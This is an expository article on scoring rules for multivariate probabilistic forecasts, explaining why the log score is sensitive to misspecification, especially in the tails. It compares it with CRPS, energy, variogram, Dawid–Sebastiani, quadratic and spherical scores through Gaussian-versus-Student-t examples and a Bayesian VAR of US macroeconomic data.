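# Why the log score is sensitive to distributional misspecification in multivariate forecasts, and which scores are used alongside it

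## How joint probability forecasts are scored

A multivariate probabilistic forecast, or joint forecast, is a probability distribution for several quantities, including how they depend on one another. Weather services issue joint forecasts for temperatures at many places, and economists issue them for inflation, output and interest rates. Analysts evaluate these forecasts with a scoring rule, a function that turns the forecast and the observed outcome into a single number. The best-known scoring rule is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the observed outcome. The log score is highly sensitive to misspecification, a mismatch between the forecast distribution and the one that generates the data, so analysts often report other scores alongside it.

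### Kinds of misspecification

Suppose tomorrow's temperatures at two neighbouring towns follow a joint normal distribution with means of 10°C and 12°C, standard deviations of 2°C and a correlation of 0.8, so a cold day in one town is usually a cold day in the other. A forecast centred on 13°C and 15°C has the wrong mean, and one with standard deviations of 1°C is overconfident because its spread is too narrow.

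A forecast that treats the towns as independent gives the correct temperature distribution for each town but misses the dependence between them. This error matters only for questions about both towns together. For example, the forecast gives a 2.5% chance that both temperatures fall more than 2°C below their means, when the real chance is nearly 10%.

Errors in the distribution's shape are harder to spot. If the real temperatures had these same means, standard deviations and correlation, but produced extreme days more often than a normal distribution implies, a normal forecast would match all of those figures and still be wrong in the tails, the regions far from the centre.

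### Proper scores and average scores

Write $S(F, y)$ for the score of forecast $F$ when the outcome is $y$, with lower scores better. If outcomes come from a true distribution $G$, the forecast has an expected score $S(F, G)$, the average of $S(F, Y)$ over outcomes $Y$ drawn from $G$. A score is proper if

$$S(G, G) \le S(F, G)$$

for every $F$ and $G$ in the class of distributions under consideration, so that no forecast has a lower expected score than the truth. It is strictly proper if only the truth reaches that minimum. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and to John McCarthy, the designer of the Lisp programming language, who stated the condition clearly in 1956.

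Some reasonable-looking scores fail this condition. For example, minus the density at the outcome, without the logarithm, favours a very narrow forecast placed where the true density is highest (Du, 2020, *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*). Using an improper score can change which forecaster ranks first. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes an experiment with five invented forecasters, one of whom, HighInfoHannah, was designed to have the best forecasts. Two strictly proper scores ranked the forecasters consistently with the design, but an improper one put PessimisticPenny first.

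Propriety concerns expected scores, and a single outcome says little about an expectation. The overconfident forecast for the two towns beats the true distribution on any day when both temperatures land close to their means. Analysts therefore score each model on many occasions and rank the models by their average,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(F_i, y_i).$$

*Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) recommends a rolling window for time series. The forecaster fits the model to a fixed length of past data, forecasts the next stretch, then moves the window forward and repeats.

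Analysts use the Diebold–Mariano test to judge whether the gap between two models' average scores could be due to chance. They take the difference between the models' scores on each occasion and compare the mean difference with its standard error. If the mean difference is large relative to that error, they reject the hypothesis that the two models forecast equally well.

### Five scores

In the formulas below, $f$ is the forecast density, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_d)$ is the outcome for $d$ quantities.

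**Log score.**

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F, y) = -\log f(y)$$

The log score's penalty grows without limit as the forecast density at the outcome shrinks toward zero. Choosing a model's parameters to minimise the total log score is maximum likelihood estimation, the standard method of fitting statistical models. The formula needs a density, but many forecasting systems produce only a set of simulated outcomes. An analyst can estimate a density from the simulations, but Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018) warn in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* that the estimate is fragile. When the outcome falls in the tails of the simulated values, the score can depend heavily on how much the analyst smoothed them.

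**CRPS**, the continuous ranked probability score, for one quantity with cumulative distribution function $F$.

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

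**Energy score.**

$$\mathrm{ES}(F, y) = E\lVert X - y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}E\lVert X - X'\rVert$$

The energy score extends the CRPS to $d$ dimensions by replacing absolute differences with straight-line distances. A more general version raises the distances to a power between 0 and 2. Small powers suit distributions with tails so heavy that the mean distance is infinite.

**Variogram score of order $p$.**

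$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F, y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\left(|y_i - y_j|^p - E|X_i - X_j|^p\right)^2$$

The variogram score compares the observed difference between each pair of quantities with the difference that the forecast expects. The analyst chooses the weights $w_{ij}$, for example to favour places close together, and usually sets the exponent $p$ to 0.5 or 1. Adding 3°C to the forecast for both towns doesn't change the difference between them, so the score stays the same. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) list this insensitivity to a shared bias among the score's known limits in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*.

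**Dawid–Sebastiani score**, for a forecast with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

$$\mathrm{DSS}(F, y) = \log\det\Sigma + (y - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(y - \mu)$$

The first term penalises a wide forecast. The second is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the squared distance of the outcome from the forecast mean, scaled by the forecast covariance. For a normal forecast, the log score is half the Dawid–Sebastiani score plus a constant, so the two scores rank normal forecasts identically. For any other forecast, the Dawid–Sebastiani score ignores everything beyond the mean and covariance. A covariance matrix estimated from simulations has an inverse only if there are more simulations than forecast quantities.

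| Score | Strictly proper? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | Yes, among distributions with a density | A density |
| CRPS | Yes for one quantity with a finite mean; only proper for a joint forecast when averaged over the quantities | Samples, or the cumulative distribution function |
| Energy score | Yes, if the mean distance is finite | Samples |
| Variogram score | No, only proper | Samples |
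| Dawid–Sebastiani score | No, only proper | Mean and covariance matrix |

Analysts often apply the CRPS to a joint forecast by averaging it over the quantities, but this average doesn't measure whether the forecast correlation is correct. Suppose two normal forecasts for the two towns both have the correct means and standard deviations, but one has the correct correlation of 0.8 and the other a correlation of zero. If the first town turns out 2°C warmer than its mean and the second 2°C colder, the outcome has a low probability density under the correlated forecast. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 10, against 2 for the independent forecast, and its log score is 7.71 against 4.22. If both towns are instead 2°C warmer, the correlated forecast scores 3.27 and the independent one still scores 4.22. The average CRPS is 1.20 for both forecasts on both days. The correlated forecast, which is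 the true distribution, has the worse log score on opposite-sign days, but these are rare enough under a correlation of 0.8 that its log score is better on average.

### Locality and divergence

The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the forecast density at the observed outcome. Whether the forecast put the rest of its probability near the outcome or far away makes no difference. Halving the density at the outcome always adds $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the score.

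The log score is essentially the only smooth proper score that depends on the forecast density only through its value at the outcome. Suppose the score is some function $s(f(y))$, and the true density is $g$. If $f$ minimises the expected score $\int g(y)\,s(f(y))\,dy$ over densities, which must integrate to one, then $g(y)\,s'(f(y))$ must take the same value at every $y$. For the score to be proper, $f = g$ must be a solution for every $g$, so $z\,s'(z)$ must be constant, and $s$ must be a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. Waghmare and Ziegel give a more general version of the proof. Some other scores, such as the Hyvärinen score, are local in a looser sense, because they also use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome.

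Researchers disagree about whether locality is a virtue. Du argues that it is, using forecasts with two separate peaks as examples. A forecast for one town might put half its probability near 5°C, in case a cold front arrives, half near 15°C, in case it does not, and none at 10°C. The CRPS is lowest when the outcome lies at the forecast's median, so this forecast would get its best possible CRPS at 10°C, even though it gave that temperature no probability. Its log score would be infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the opposite danger, that the log score harshly penalises a low density at the outcome even when most of the forecast's probability is close by, while the CRPS gives credit for being near. That credit is appealing when forecasting a town's temperature, because a forecast that is half a degree off is nearly as useful as an exact one.

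The cost of using a wrong forecast over the long run is its divergence, the expected score of the forecast minus the expected score of the true distribution:

$$d(F, G) = S(F, G) - S(G, G).$$

A proper score has a divergence that is never negative. For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$d(F, G) = \int g(y)\log\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}\,dy,$$

and for the CRPS it is the area under the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions,

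$$d(F, G) = \int \left(F(x) - G(x)\right)^2 dx.$$

Much of the log score's sensitivity to the tails comes from the difference between these two integrals. The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the ratio of the two densities. If the forecast density in some region is a thousandth of the true density, each outcome there scores about 6.9 worse than it would under the true density, and if it is a millionth, about 13.8 worse. The CRPS depends instead on the difference between cumulative probabilities. Far out in the tails, both cumulative probabilities are close to 0 or close to 1, so their difference is tiny even when one distribution makes an extreme day a thousand times more likely than the other does.

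The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also asymmetric, because it averages over outcomes from the true distribution. A forecast that leaves out events that do happen can receive a very large penalty, while one that includes events that never happen is penalized only because it leaves less probability for the events that do. The CRPS divergence stays the same if the forecast and true distributions are swapped.

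### The order of wrong forecasts

Under a proper score, no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, but this does not determine how two incorrect forecasts rank against each other. Their ranking depends on their divergences from the truth, and each score has its own divergence. Two strictly proper scores can therefore agree that the true distribution is best but rank incorrect forecasts differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this disagreement persists even with infinitely many observations.

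In a simple example from Du, the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two forecasters use the right mean, but one's standard deviation is too large by some factor and the other's is too small by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the expected scores are as follows.

| Forecast | Expected log score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution, standard deviation 1 | 1.42 | 0.56 |
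| Too wide, standard deviation 2 | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| Too narrow, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.61 |

The wide forecast scores better under the log score, and the narrow one scores better under the CRPS. The two score equally under the spherical score, which is also strictly proper. Du cautions that the example shows only that the ranking can depend on the score, not that wide or narrow forecasts generally do better under any of the three.

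How often such reversals occur depends on how far forecasters are from ideal conditions. Patton (2020) proves in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that all proper scores rank two forecasts the same way if three conditions hold: both models are correctly specified, neither has errors in its estimated parameters, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. If any condition fails, as at least one does in almost every real comparison, the ranking may depend on the score.

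In one of Patton's simulations, two strictly proper versions of the CRPS rank the same pair of forecasts differently. The simulated data resemble daily US stock returns, with volatility that changes over time and a longer tail on the side of losses. One forecast is a normal distribution with its variance estimated from the past 100 days, and the other is the empirical distribution of returns over those 100 days. Over 10,000 simulated observations, the normal forecast scores better when the CRPS weights all outcomes equally. When enough of the weight is shifted towards large losses, the empirical forecast scores better, because the normal distribution has the wrong shape in that tail.

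Researchers draw different practical conclusions from this. Du wants the log score in every evaluation. Pic and colleagues recommend several scores, each aimed at a specific feature, because an analyst cannot tell from a ranking by one all-purpose score which error produced it. Patton warns that using several scores can make the result unclear, since one forecaster may be best on the first and worst on the second, and recommends that survey organisers announce a single score in advance. The last two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. A forecaster who must choose which imperfections to tolerate needs to know the score beforehand, while an analyst diagnosing a model has good reason to use several.

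## A worked example: Gaussian forecasts of heavy-tailed data in ten dimensions

Suppose a forecaster issues a joint forecast for the temperatures in ten towns and gets every mean, standard deviation and correlation exactly right. Only the shape of the distribution is wrong. The forecast is Gaussian (normal), while the true distribution is a multivariate Student t with 6 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails (the fewer the degrees of freedom, the heavier the tails).

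For a single town, the two distributions look much alike. The temperature falls more than 2 standard deviations from its mean on 5.0% of days under the t distribution and 4.6% under the Gaussian. The relative difference grows farther from the mean. Beyond 3 standard deviations, the figures are 1.0% and 0.27%, or about four days a year compared with one, and beyond 5 they are 0.09% and 0.00006%.

This forecast has the true mean and covariance matrix, which gives it the lowest expected log score of any Gaussian. The difference between its expected score and that of the true distribution is therefore due entirely to its Gaussian shape.

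### How the two log scores grow

Write $q$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance of the outcome from the mean. When the quantities are uncorrelated, $q$ is the sum of their squared errors, each measured in standard deviations, so ten towns that are all 2 standard deviations from their means give $q = 40$. The average of $q$ is $d$, the number of quantities, under both distributions. The two log scores are

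$$\mathrm{LogS}_{\text{Gauss}} = \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac{q}{2},$$

$$\mathrm{LogS}_{t} = \log 2 + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 4\pi - \log\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{6+d}{2}\right) + \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac{6+d}{2}\log\!\left(1+\tfrac{q}{4}\right).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the true covariance matrix and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, with $\Gamma(8) = 7! = 5040$. The terms in $\det\Sigma$ cancel in the difference between the two scores.

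The Gaussian score rises linearly with $q$, while the t score rises only with its logarithm. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, describe the same contrast: the log of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from the centre, while the log of a t density falls much more slowly.

*Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) measures a score's sensitivity to outliers by the power of the outcome with which the score grows. For a Gaussian forecast of one quantity, the log score grows with the square of the outcome and the CRPS grows linearly. The power also depends on the forecast. Both scores grow linearly for a Laplace forecast, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak. The difference between two forecasts' energy scores stays bounded however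 extreme the outcome, unlike the difference between their log scores.

An outlier can decide how two models rank even when both predict it badly. In an example from Bolin and Wallin, two Gaussian models each predict two quantities. For the first, both models have a mean of 0, the sharper model has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other 0.1, and the observed value is 0. For the second, the sharper model has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.80, the other has a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.85, and the observed value is 0.5. Compared with the other model, the sharper one gains 2.30 in log score on the first quantity and loses 2.36 on the second. It therefore ranks lower, although it was much more precise about the first quantity and about equally wrong about the second. The CRPS gives the same ranking here.

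### Single days with ten quantities

With $d = 10$, the Gaussian score minus the t score is $4.37 + q/2 - 8\log(1 + q/4)$. The table shows the scores on four days for uncorrelated quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| $q$ | Gaussian log score | t log score | Gaussian minus t | True chance of a larger $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.19 | 8.07 | +2.12 | 95% |
| 10 | 14.19 | 14.85 | −0.66 | 32% |
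| 40 | 29.19 | 24.01 | +5.18 | 2.0% |
| 90 | 54.19 | 30.08 | +24.11 | 0.24% |

On an ordinary day, with $q = 10$, the Gaussian forecast scores better by 0.66. A single day with $q = 90$, when every town's value is about 3 standard deviations from its mean, cancels the gain from about 37 such days. A day at least that extreme occurs about once in 420 days under the true distribution, but would occur about once in 190 trillion days under the Gaussian. The US economy produced an outcome as surprising as this in one quarter of 1980.

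The Gaussian also loses on quiet days. The t distribution has a higher peak to go with its heavier tails, and at the exact centre its density is 79 times the Gaussian's. The expected loss of 0.62 per day therefore has three parts:

- Days with $q$ below about 6 make up 43% of the total and add 0.44 to the Gaussian's expected loss.
- Days with $q$ between 6 and 20 make up 47% and take 0.22 off it. The Gaussian never wins by more than 0.72 on any of them.
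- Days with $q$ above 20 make up 10% and add 0.40. Of this, 0.29 comes from the one day in 50 with $q$ above 40.

Quiet days add small, frequent losses, but the large losses on rare extreme days make the average score slow to converge. The daily difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 3.4, more than five times its mean. If the days are independent, the expected gap takes about 120 days to reach two standard errors in a Diebold–Mariano test. A 50-day evaluation has a 37% chance of containing no day with $q$ above 40, in which case the expected gap is only 0.34 a day.

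### Why the loss grows with the number of quantities

Averaging the difference between the two scores over the true distribution gives the Gaussian's divergence,

$$D_d = \log\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{6+d}{2}\right) - \left(1+\tfrac{d}{2}\right)\log 2 + \tfrac{d}{2} - \tfrac{6+d}{2}\left[\psi\!\left(\tfrac{6+d}{2}\right) - \psi(3)\right],$$

where $\psi$ is the derivative of $\log\Gamma$. For ten quantities the bracket equals $\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15+\tfrac16+\tfrac17 = 1.093$, and the divergence is $4.37 + 5 - 8 \times 1.093 = 0.62$.

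| Quantities | Divergence | Divergence per quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.062 |
| 50 | 4.57 | 0.091 |

Going from one quantity to ten multiplies the divergence by 21. If the ten quantities were independent, each with its own t distribution, the divergence would be only ten times that of a single quantity, or 0.30. But the extreme values of a multivariate t also tend to occur together, unlike those of a Gaussian.

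This clustering comes from a scale factor that all the quantities share. To sample from the t distribution, a computer first draws a random number $V$, which averages 1, and then draws all the quantities together from a Gaussian with covariance $V\Sigma$. On a day with $V = 4$, every town's temperature has twice its usual standard deviation. Two towns' temperatures can be uncorrelated and still dependent, because a large error in one makes a large $V$ more likely, and therefore a large error in the other.

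A forecaster who knew each day's $V$ in advance could issue a Gaussian with covariance $V\Sigma$. On a day with scale factor $V$, the fixed Gaussian loses to this forecaster by $\tfrac{d}{2}(V - 1 - \log V)$ in expected log score, which averages 0.115 per quantity across days. The t forecast also loses, because it too is issued without knowing $V$, but its average loss grows slowly, from 0.085 with one quantity to 0.52 with ten and 1.17 with fifty. The divergence $D_d$ is the fixed Gaussian's average loss minus the t's. The t's loss cancels most of the Gaussian's when there is one quantity but little of it when there are many, so the divergence per quantity climbs toward 0.115, and for large $d$ the total divergence grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

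If all ten towns are 2 standard deviations from their means on the same day, the deviations are ten separate unlikely events under the Gaussian, and their penalties add up. Under the t, a single large value of $V$ largely accounts for all ten.

### Infinite variance and the far tail

The expected Gaussian log score contains half the average of $q$. A t distribution with 2 or fewer degrees of freedom has infinite variance, so for such data both the average of $q$ and the expected log score are infinite for every Gaussian forecast. In practice, the average score does not converge, because each new record outcome pushes it up again. The expected CRPS is finite as long as the mean is, which requires more than 1 degree of freedom.

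With a Gaussian forecast, the Diebold–Mariano significance test works only if the expected value of $q^2$ is finite. When the data have 4 or fewer degrees of freedom, that expected value is infinite, even if their variance is finite.

The log score is very sensitive to tail errors within the range of the data but hardly sensitive to errors farther out, so a good log score does not guarantee correct tails. Waghmare and Ziegel list the inability to assess tail properties among the limits of proper scores in general, because for a given true distribution, forecasts with a different kind of tail can have an arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose a forecast density matches the true density out to a distance that outcomes exceed once in a billion days, and is a thousandth of it beyond that. This error adds less than 7 billionths to the divergence.

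### Correct tails against correct correlations

Next, we compare two imperfect forecasts. The ten quantities again follow a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, each with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.2. Forecast A is the Gaussian with the correct covariance matrix. Forecast B is a t distribution with the correct tails but every correlation set to zero.

Forecast A's divergence under the log score is 0.62, as before, because $D_d$ does not depend on the correlations. Forecast B's divergence is harder to calculate exactly, but the shared scale factor gives an upper bound. Suppose the evaluator could see $V$ as well as the outcome. Given $V$, the true distribution is a Gaussian with covariance $VR$, where $R$ is the true correlation matrix, and Forecast B is a Gaussian with covariance $V$ times the identity matrix. The divergence between these two Gaussians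 is the same for every $V$:

$$-\tfrac12\log\det R = -\tfrac12\log\left(0.8^9 \times 2.8\right) = 0.49.$$

Hiding $V$ from the evaluator cannot increase the divergence, because less information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. Forecast B's divergence is therefore at most 0.49, and the log score ranks it ahead of Forecast A. The same bound guarantees this ranking for any common correlation between 0 and about 0.23.

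Whether Forecast B deserves first place depends on how the forecast will be used. Suppose an energy company needs to forecast the total of the ten quantities, because the total drives demand for heating. The true standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{28} = 5.3$. Forecast A gets this right. Forecast B gives $\sqrt{10} = 3.2$, which is 40% too low.

Forecast B's correct tails make up for this only at the far extreme. The true probability that the total exceeds its mean by more than 3 true standard deviations is 0.52%, compared with 0.13% under Forecast A and 0.04% under Forecast B. Forecast B is more accurate than Forecast A only beyond about 3.6 true standard deviations, where both forecasts' probabilities are far too low.

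Other scores split on the two forecasts.

| Score | Divergence of A (Gaussian, correct correlations) | Divergence of B (t, zero correlations) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.62 | At most 0.49 | B |
| Average CRPS | 0.0015 | 0 | B |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 0 | 0.98 | A |
| Variogram score, order 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | A |

The average CRPS ranks Forecast B first because B has the correct distribution for each individual quantity. Forecast A and the true distribution get the same Dawid–Sebastiani score because they have the same mean and covariance matrix.

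The variogram score penalises both errors, with a smaller gap between the forecasts. The true mean of the square root of the absolute difference between two quantities is 0.884. Forecast A gives 0.925 because it has the wrong shape, and Forecast B gives 0.935 because uncorrelated quantities lie farther apart. The score squares these errors, so Forecast B's divergence is about 1.6 times Forecast A's. This ratio depends on the order of the score. With order 1 it is 3.4. With order 2, Forecast A's divergence is zero, because the score then depends only on the variances of the differences, which Forecast A has right.

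An analyst who saw only the log score would pick Forecast B and might conclude that the correlations were not worth modelling. The wrong shape is the larger error in Kullback–Leibler terms, but the log score does not show that ignoring the correlations spoils forecasts of the total.

### Selten's objection

The economist Reinhard Selten (1998) argues in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* that the log score is hypersensitive, because a minute difference between two small probabilities can have a very large effect on it.

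One forecaster gives a fair coin a 55% chance of landing heads, and another gives a one-in-a-million chance to an event whose true chance is one in a thousand. Under the log score, these errors are about equally serious, with divergences of 0.0050 for the coin and 0.0059 for the rare event. If the second forecaster had rounded the probability down to zero, the divergence would be infinite. The quadratic score that Selten recommends adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. Under that score, the divergences are 0.005 for the coin and 0.000002 for the rare event, and rounding down to zero hardly changes the second figure.

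Selten also requires neutrality, which Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, explains as the divergence staying the same when the forecast and the truth are swapped. Neutrality is one of four properties that together uniquely determine the quadratic score, up to a change of scale and starting point. The log score violates it. In the ten-dimensional example, a Gaussian forecast of t data has a divergence of 0.62, while a t forecast of Gaussian data has a divergence of 0.26. A forecaster unsure which distribution is true therefore has a reason, under the log score, to choose the heavier tails.

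Neutrality has some appeal when comparing two scientific theories, neither of which should be favored in advance. It is less convincing for forecasts that people act on, because failing to warn of a disaster and raising a false alarm seldom do equal harm.

### The defence from likelihood and betting

Defenders of the log score reply that a forecast should receive a large penalty if it gives almost no probability to something that then happens. Their main argument comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose an analyst starts with equal confidence in two forecasting models. After each outcome, the analyst multiplies the odds between the models by the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the densities they assigned to that outcome. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between the models' log scores. A day with $q = 90$ moves the odds against the Gaussian by a factor of about 30 billion, while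 a day with $q = 10$ moves them in its favour by a factor of 1.9.

Bickel notes that the log score is the only scoring rule consistent with this way of weighting forecasters and with the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on competing models only through the probabilities the models gave to what was observed. Other scores can favor a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a lower probability. Suppose one forecaster gives three possible outcomes probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, another gives them 48%, 26% and 26%, and the first outcome happens. The second forecaster gets better quadratic and spherical scores. Bickel remarks that students graded in this way would probably find it unfair.

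The earlier proof that the log score is the only score that depends solely on the density at the outcome assumed a smooth score. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, shows that this assumption is unnecessary for forecasts over a set of categories. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability placed close to the true value should count when judging a scientist's final conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this debatable and describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in which scoring only the density caused problems. The outcomes took particular discrete values but entrants submitted continuous densities, so they could improve their log scores by placing artificially tall, narrow spikes on those values.

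The betting argument leads to the same arithmetic. If a gambler spreads all their wealth over the possible outcomes in proportion to one forecast, at odds set by a rival forecast, each bet multiplies their wealth by the ratio of the two densities at the outcome. The logarithm of their wealth therefore changes by the difference in log scores. A gambler who bets on the Gaussian at the t distribution's odds nearly doubles their money on a day with $q = 10$, but keeps only about one thirty-billionth of it on a day with $q = 90$.

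Few forecast users are in this position. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) accepts that tails matter greatly for pure inference and for gambling or setting odds, where losses have no limit, but argues that many real decisions call for less weight on rare observations. The energy company with ten towns has a limited loss on any one freezing day, and it uses the forecast of the total every day.

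The Bayes factor argument is also limited because Bayes factors compare whole models. A day with $q = 90$ counts against everything in the Gaussian model, including its correlations, although it provides little evidence about whether the correlations are right. This would not matter if one of the two models were true, because the evidence would eventually favour it. But neither Forecast A nor Forecast B is true, so the growing odds in favour of B show only that B is closer to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

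The same sensitivity affects model fitting. When a model is misspecified, Bayesian estimation settles on the parameters that minimize its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) warns that these parameters can change greatly after a slight change to the model's tails or the removal of one outlier. It also describes fitting with a proper score other than the log score.

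### Quadratic and spherical scores

The most direct repair is to keep using the density but limit the penalty. For a forecast density $f$, the quadratic and spherical scores are

$$\mathrm{QS}(f, y) = \int f(x)^2\,dx - 2f(y), \qquad \mathrm{SphS}(f, y) = -\frac{f(y)}{\left(\int f(x)^2\,dx\right)^{1/2}}.$$

Both are strictly proper. The integral discourages overly narrow forecasts, which a score equal to minus the density would reward. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) give the divergence of the quadratic score as $\int (f(x) - g(x))^2\,dx$, the squared difference between the forecast and true densities integrated over all outcomes.

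In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) present the quadratic and spherical scores as alternatives for cases where the log score fails because the forecast density is zero. When $f(y)$ is zero, the spherical score is zero and the quadratic score equals the integral of the squared density, so the penalty for any single outcome is limited.

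With a few categories, the choice among the three scores often makes little difference. Bickel examined five years of results from a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions. The students' ranks by total log score and total quadratic score had a correlation of 0.991. In an older experiment by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, in which 72 people forecast stock prices using five categories, the correlation was only 0.864 for average scores over ten sessions. In Bickel's simulations, agreement also weakened as the number of categories grew.

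Densities in ten dimensions are a much harder case, because they vary by many orders of magnitude. For a standard Gaussian, with uncorrelated quantities and standard deviations of 1, the integral in the quadratic score is

$$\int f(x)^2\,dx = (2\pi)^{-d}\int e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2}dx = (2\pi)^{-d}\,\pi^{d/2} = (4\pi)^{-d/2}.$$

This is 0.28 for one quantity, 0.0000032 for ten and about $3 \times 10^{-28}$ for fifty. Shrinkage alone would be harmless, because multiplying all the scores by the same large number doesn't change any ranking, but the density shrinks much faster away from the centre than at it. With ten quantities, the Gaussian density on a typical day, with $q = 10$, is 0.7% of its peak. The $-2f(y)$ term is therefore large only on unusually quiet days. Under the true t distribution, only 4.5% of days have $q$ below 2, yet they have an outsized influence on the average.

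On an extreme day, the quadratic score can rank the two forecasts in the opposite order to the log score. When $q = 90$, both densities are practically zero, so each forecast's score is practically equal to the integral of its squared density. For uncorrelated quantities, that integral is 0.0000032 for the Gaussian and nearly 18 times as large, 0.000056, for the t distribution, which has a taller peak. The Gaussian therefore gets the better (lower) score, although it gave that day a density 30 billion times lower. The t distribution still scores better on average, as propriety requires, because of its scores on quiet days.

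The quadratic and spherical scores, which cap the penalty, also rank Forecast A below Forecast B. Although Forecast A has the correct correlations, its divergence is about 4.3 times Forecast B's under both scores, a wider margin than under the log score. The cap removes the influence of the tails, but these scores give most of their weight to the peak, where the Gaussian density is far too low.

The quadratic and spherical scores have a further problem when the forecast spread changes from day to day. Halving all ten standard deviations multiplies the density at corresponding outcomes by 1,024. The quadratic score grows by the same factor and the spherical score by 32, so the days with the narrowest forecasts dominate the average. The same change only adds a constant to the log score. The log score therefore penalizes a small error of a given size relative to the true spread equally on calm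 and volatile days, a property Bolin and Wallin call local scale invariance.

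## One quarter of 1980 in a model of the US economy

Economists often forecast inflation, output and interest rates together with a vector autoregression, a model in which each series depends on the recent values of all the series. For a vector $y_t$ holding the values in quarter $t$, a simple version is

$$y_t = c + \Pi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \Pi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \Sigma).$$

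The matrices $\Pi_1, \dots, \Pi_p$ contain the coefficients, $\varepsilon_t$ is the unpredictable shock in quarter $t$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the shocks.

With three series and four lags, the model has 36 of these coefficients, too many for a few decades of quarterly data to determine precisely. A Bayesian vector autoregression therefore starts from a prior distribution that keeps most coefficients near zero unless the data provide good evidence otherwise. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution for the parameters, written together as $\theta$. The forecast density for the next quarter is an average over that posterior:

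$$p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) = \int p(y_t \mid \theta, y_{1:t-1})\, p(\theta \mid y_{1:t-1})\, d\theta.$$

To score the model over a test period that runs from quarter $t_0 + 1$ to quarter $T$, the analyst adds up the log scores:

$$\mathrm{LogS}_{\text{total}} = -\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}).$$

Each term in the total log score covers all the series at once, and the model updates its parameters after every quarter. Because the total is a sum, one very badly forecast quarter can outweigh decades of small differences.

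### Five runs, five answers

Gustafsson and Villani study a model of this kind with three US series: growth in real GDP, inflation in the GDP deflator, and the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers. Their data cover 243 quarters, from the second quarter of 1959 to the end of 2019. They train the model on the first 43 quarters and test it on the other 200, which start in 1970. The prior centres long-run growth on 3%, inflation on 2% and the interest rate on 5%.

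They use the total log score to choose one setting, the overall shrinkage. A smaller value pulls the coefficients harder towards the prior.

Researchers usually estimate the score by simulation. For each test quarter, they draw several thousand parameter values from the posterior, calculate the density of the observed outcome under each, average these densities and take the logarithm. Gustafsson and Villani ran this procedure five times with 5,000 draws per quarter, changing only the random numbers. They did the same with another estimator based on marginal likelihoods.

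| Shrinkage chosen by | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual estimator | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Marginal-likelihood estimator | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The data and the candidate models were the same in every run, so the range from 0.30 to 0.80 is pure simulation noise.

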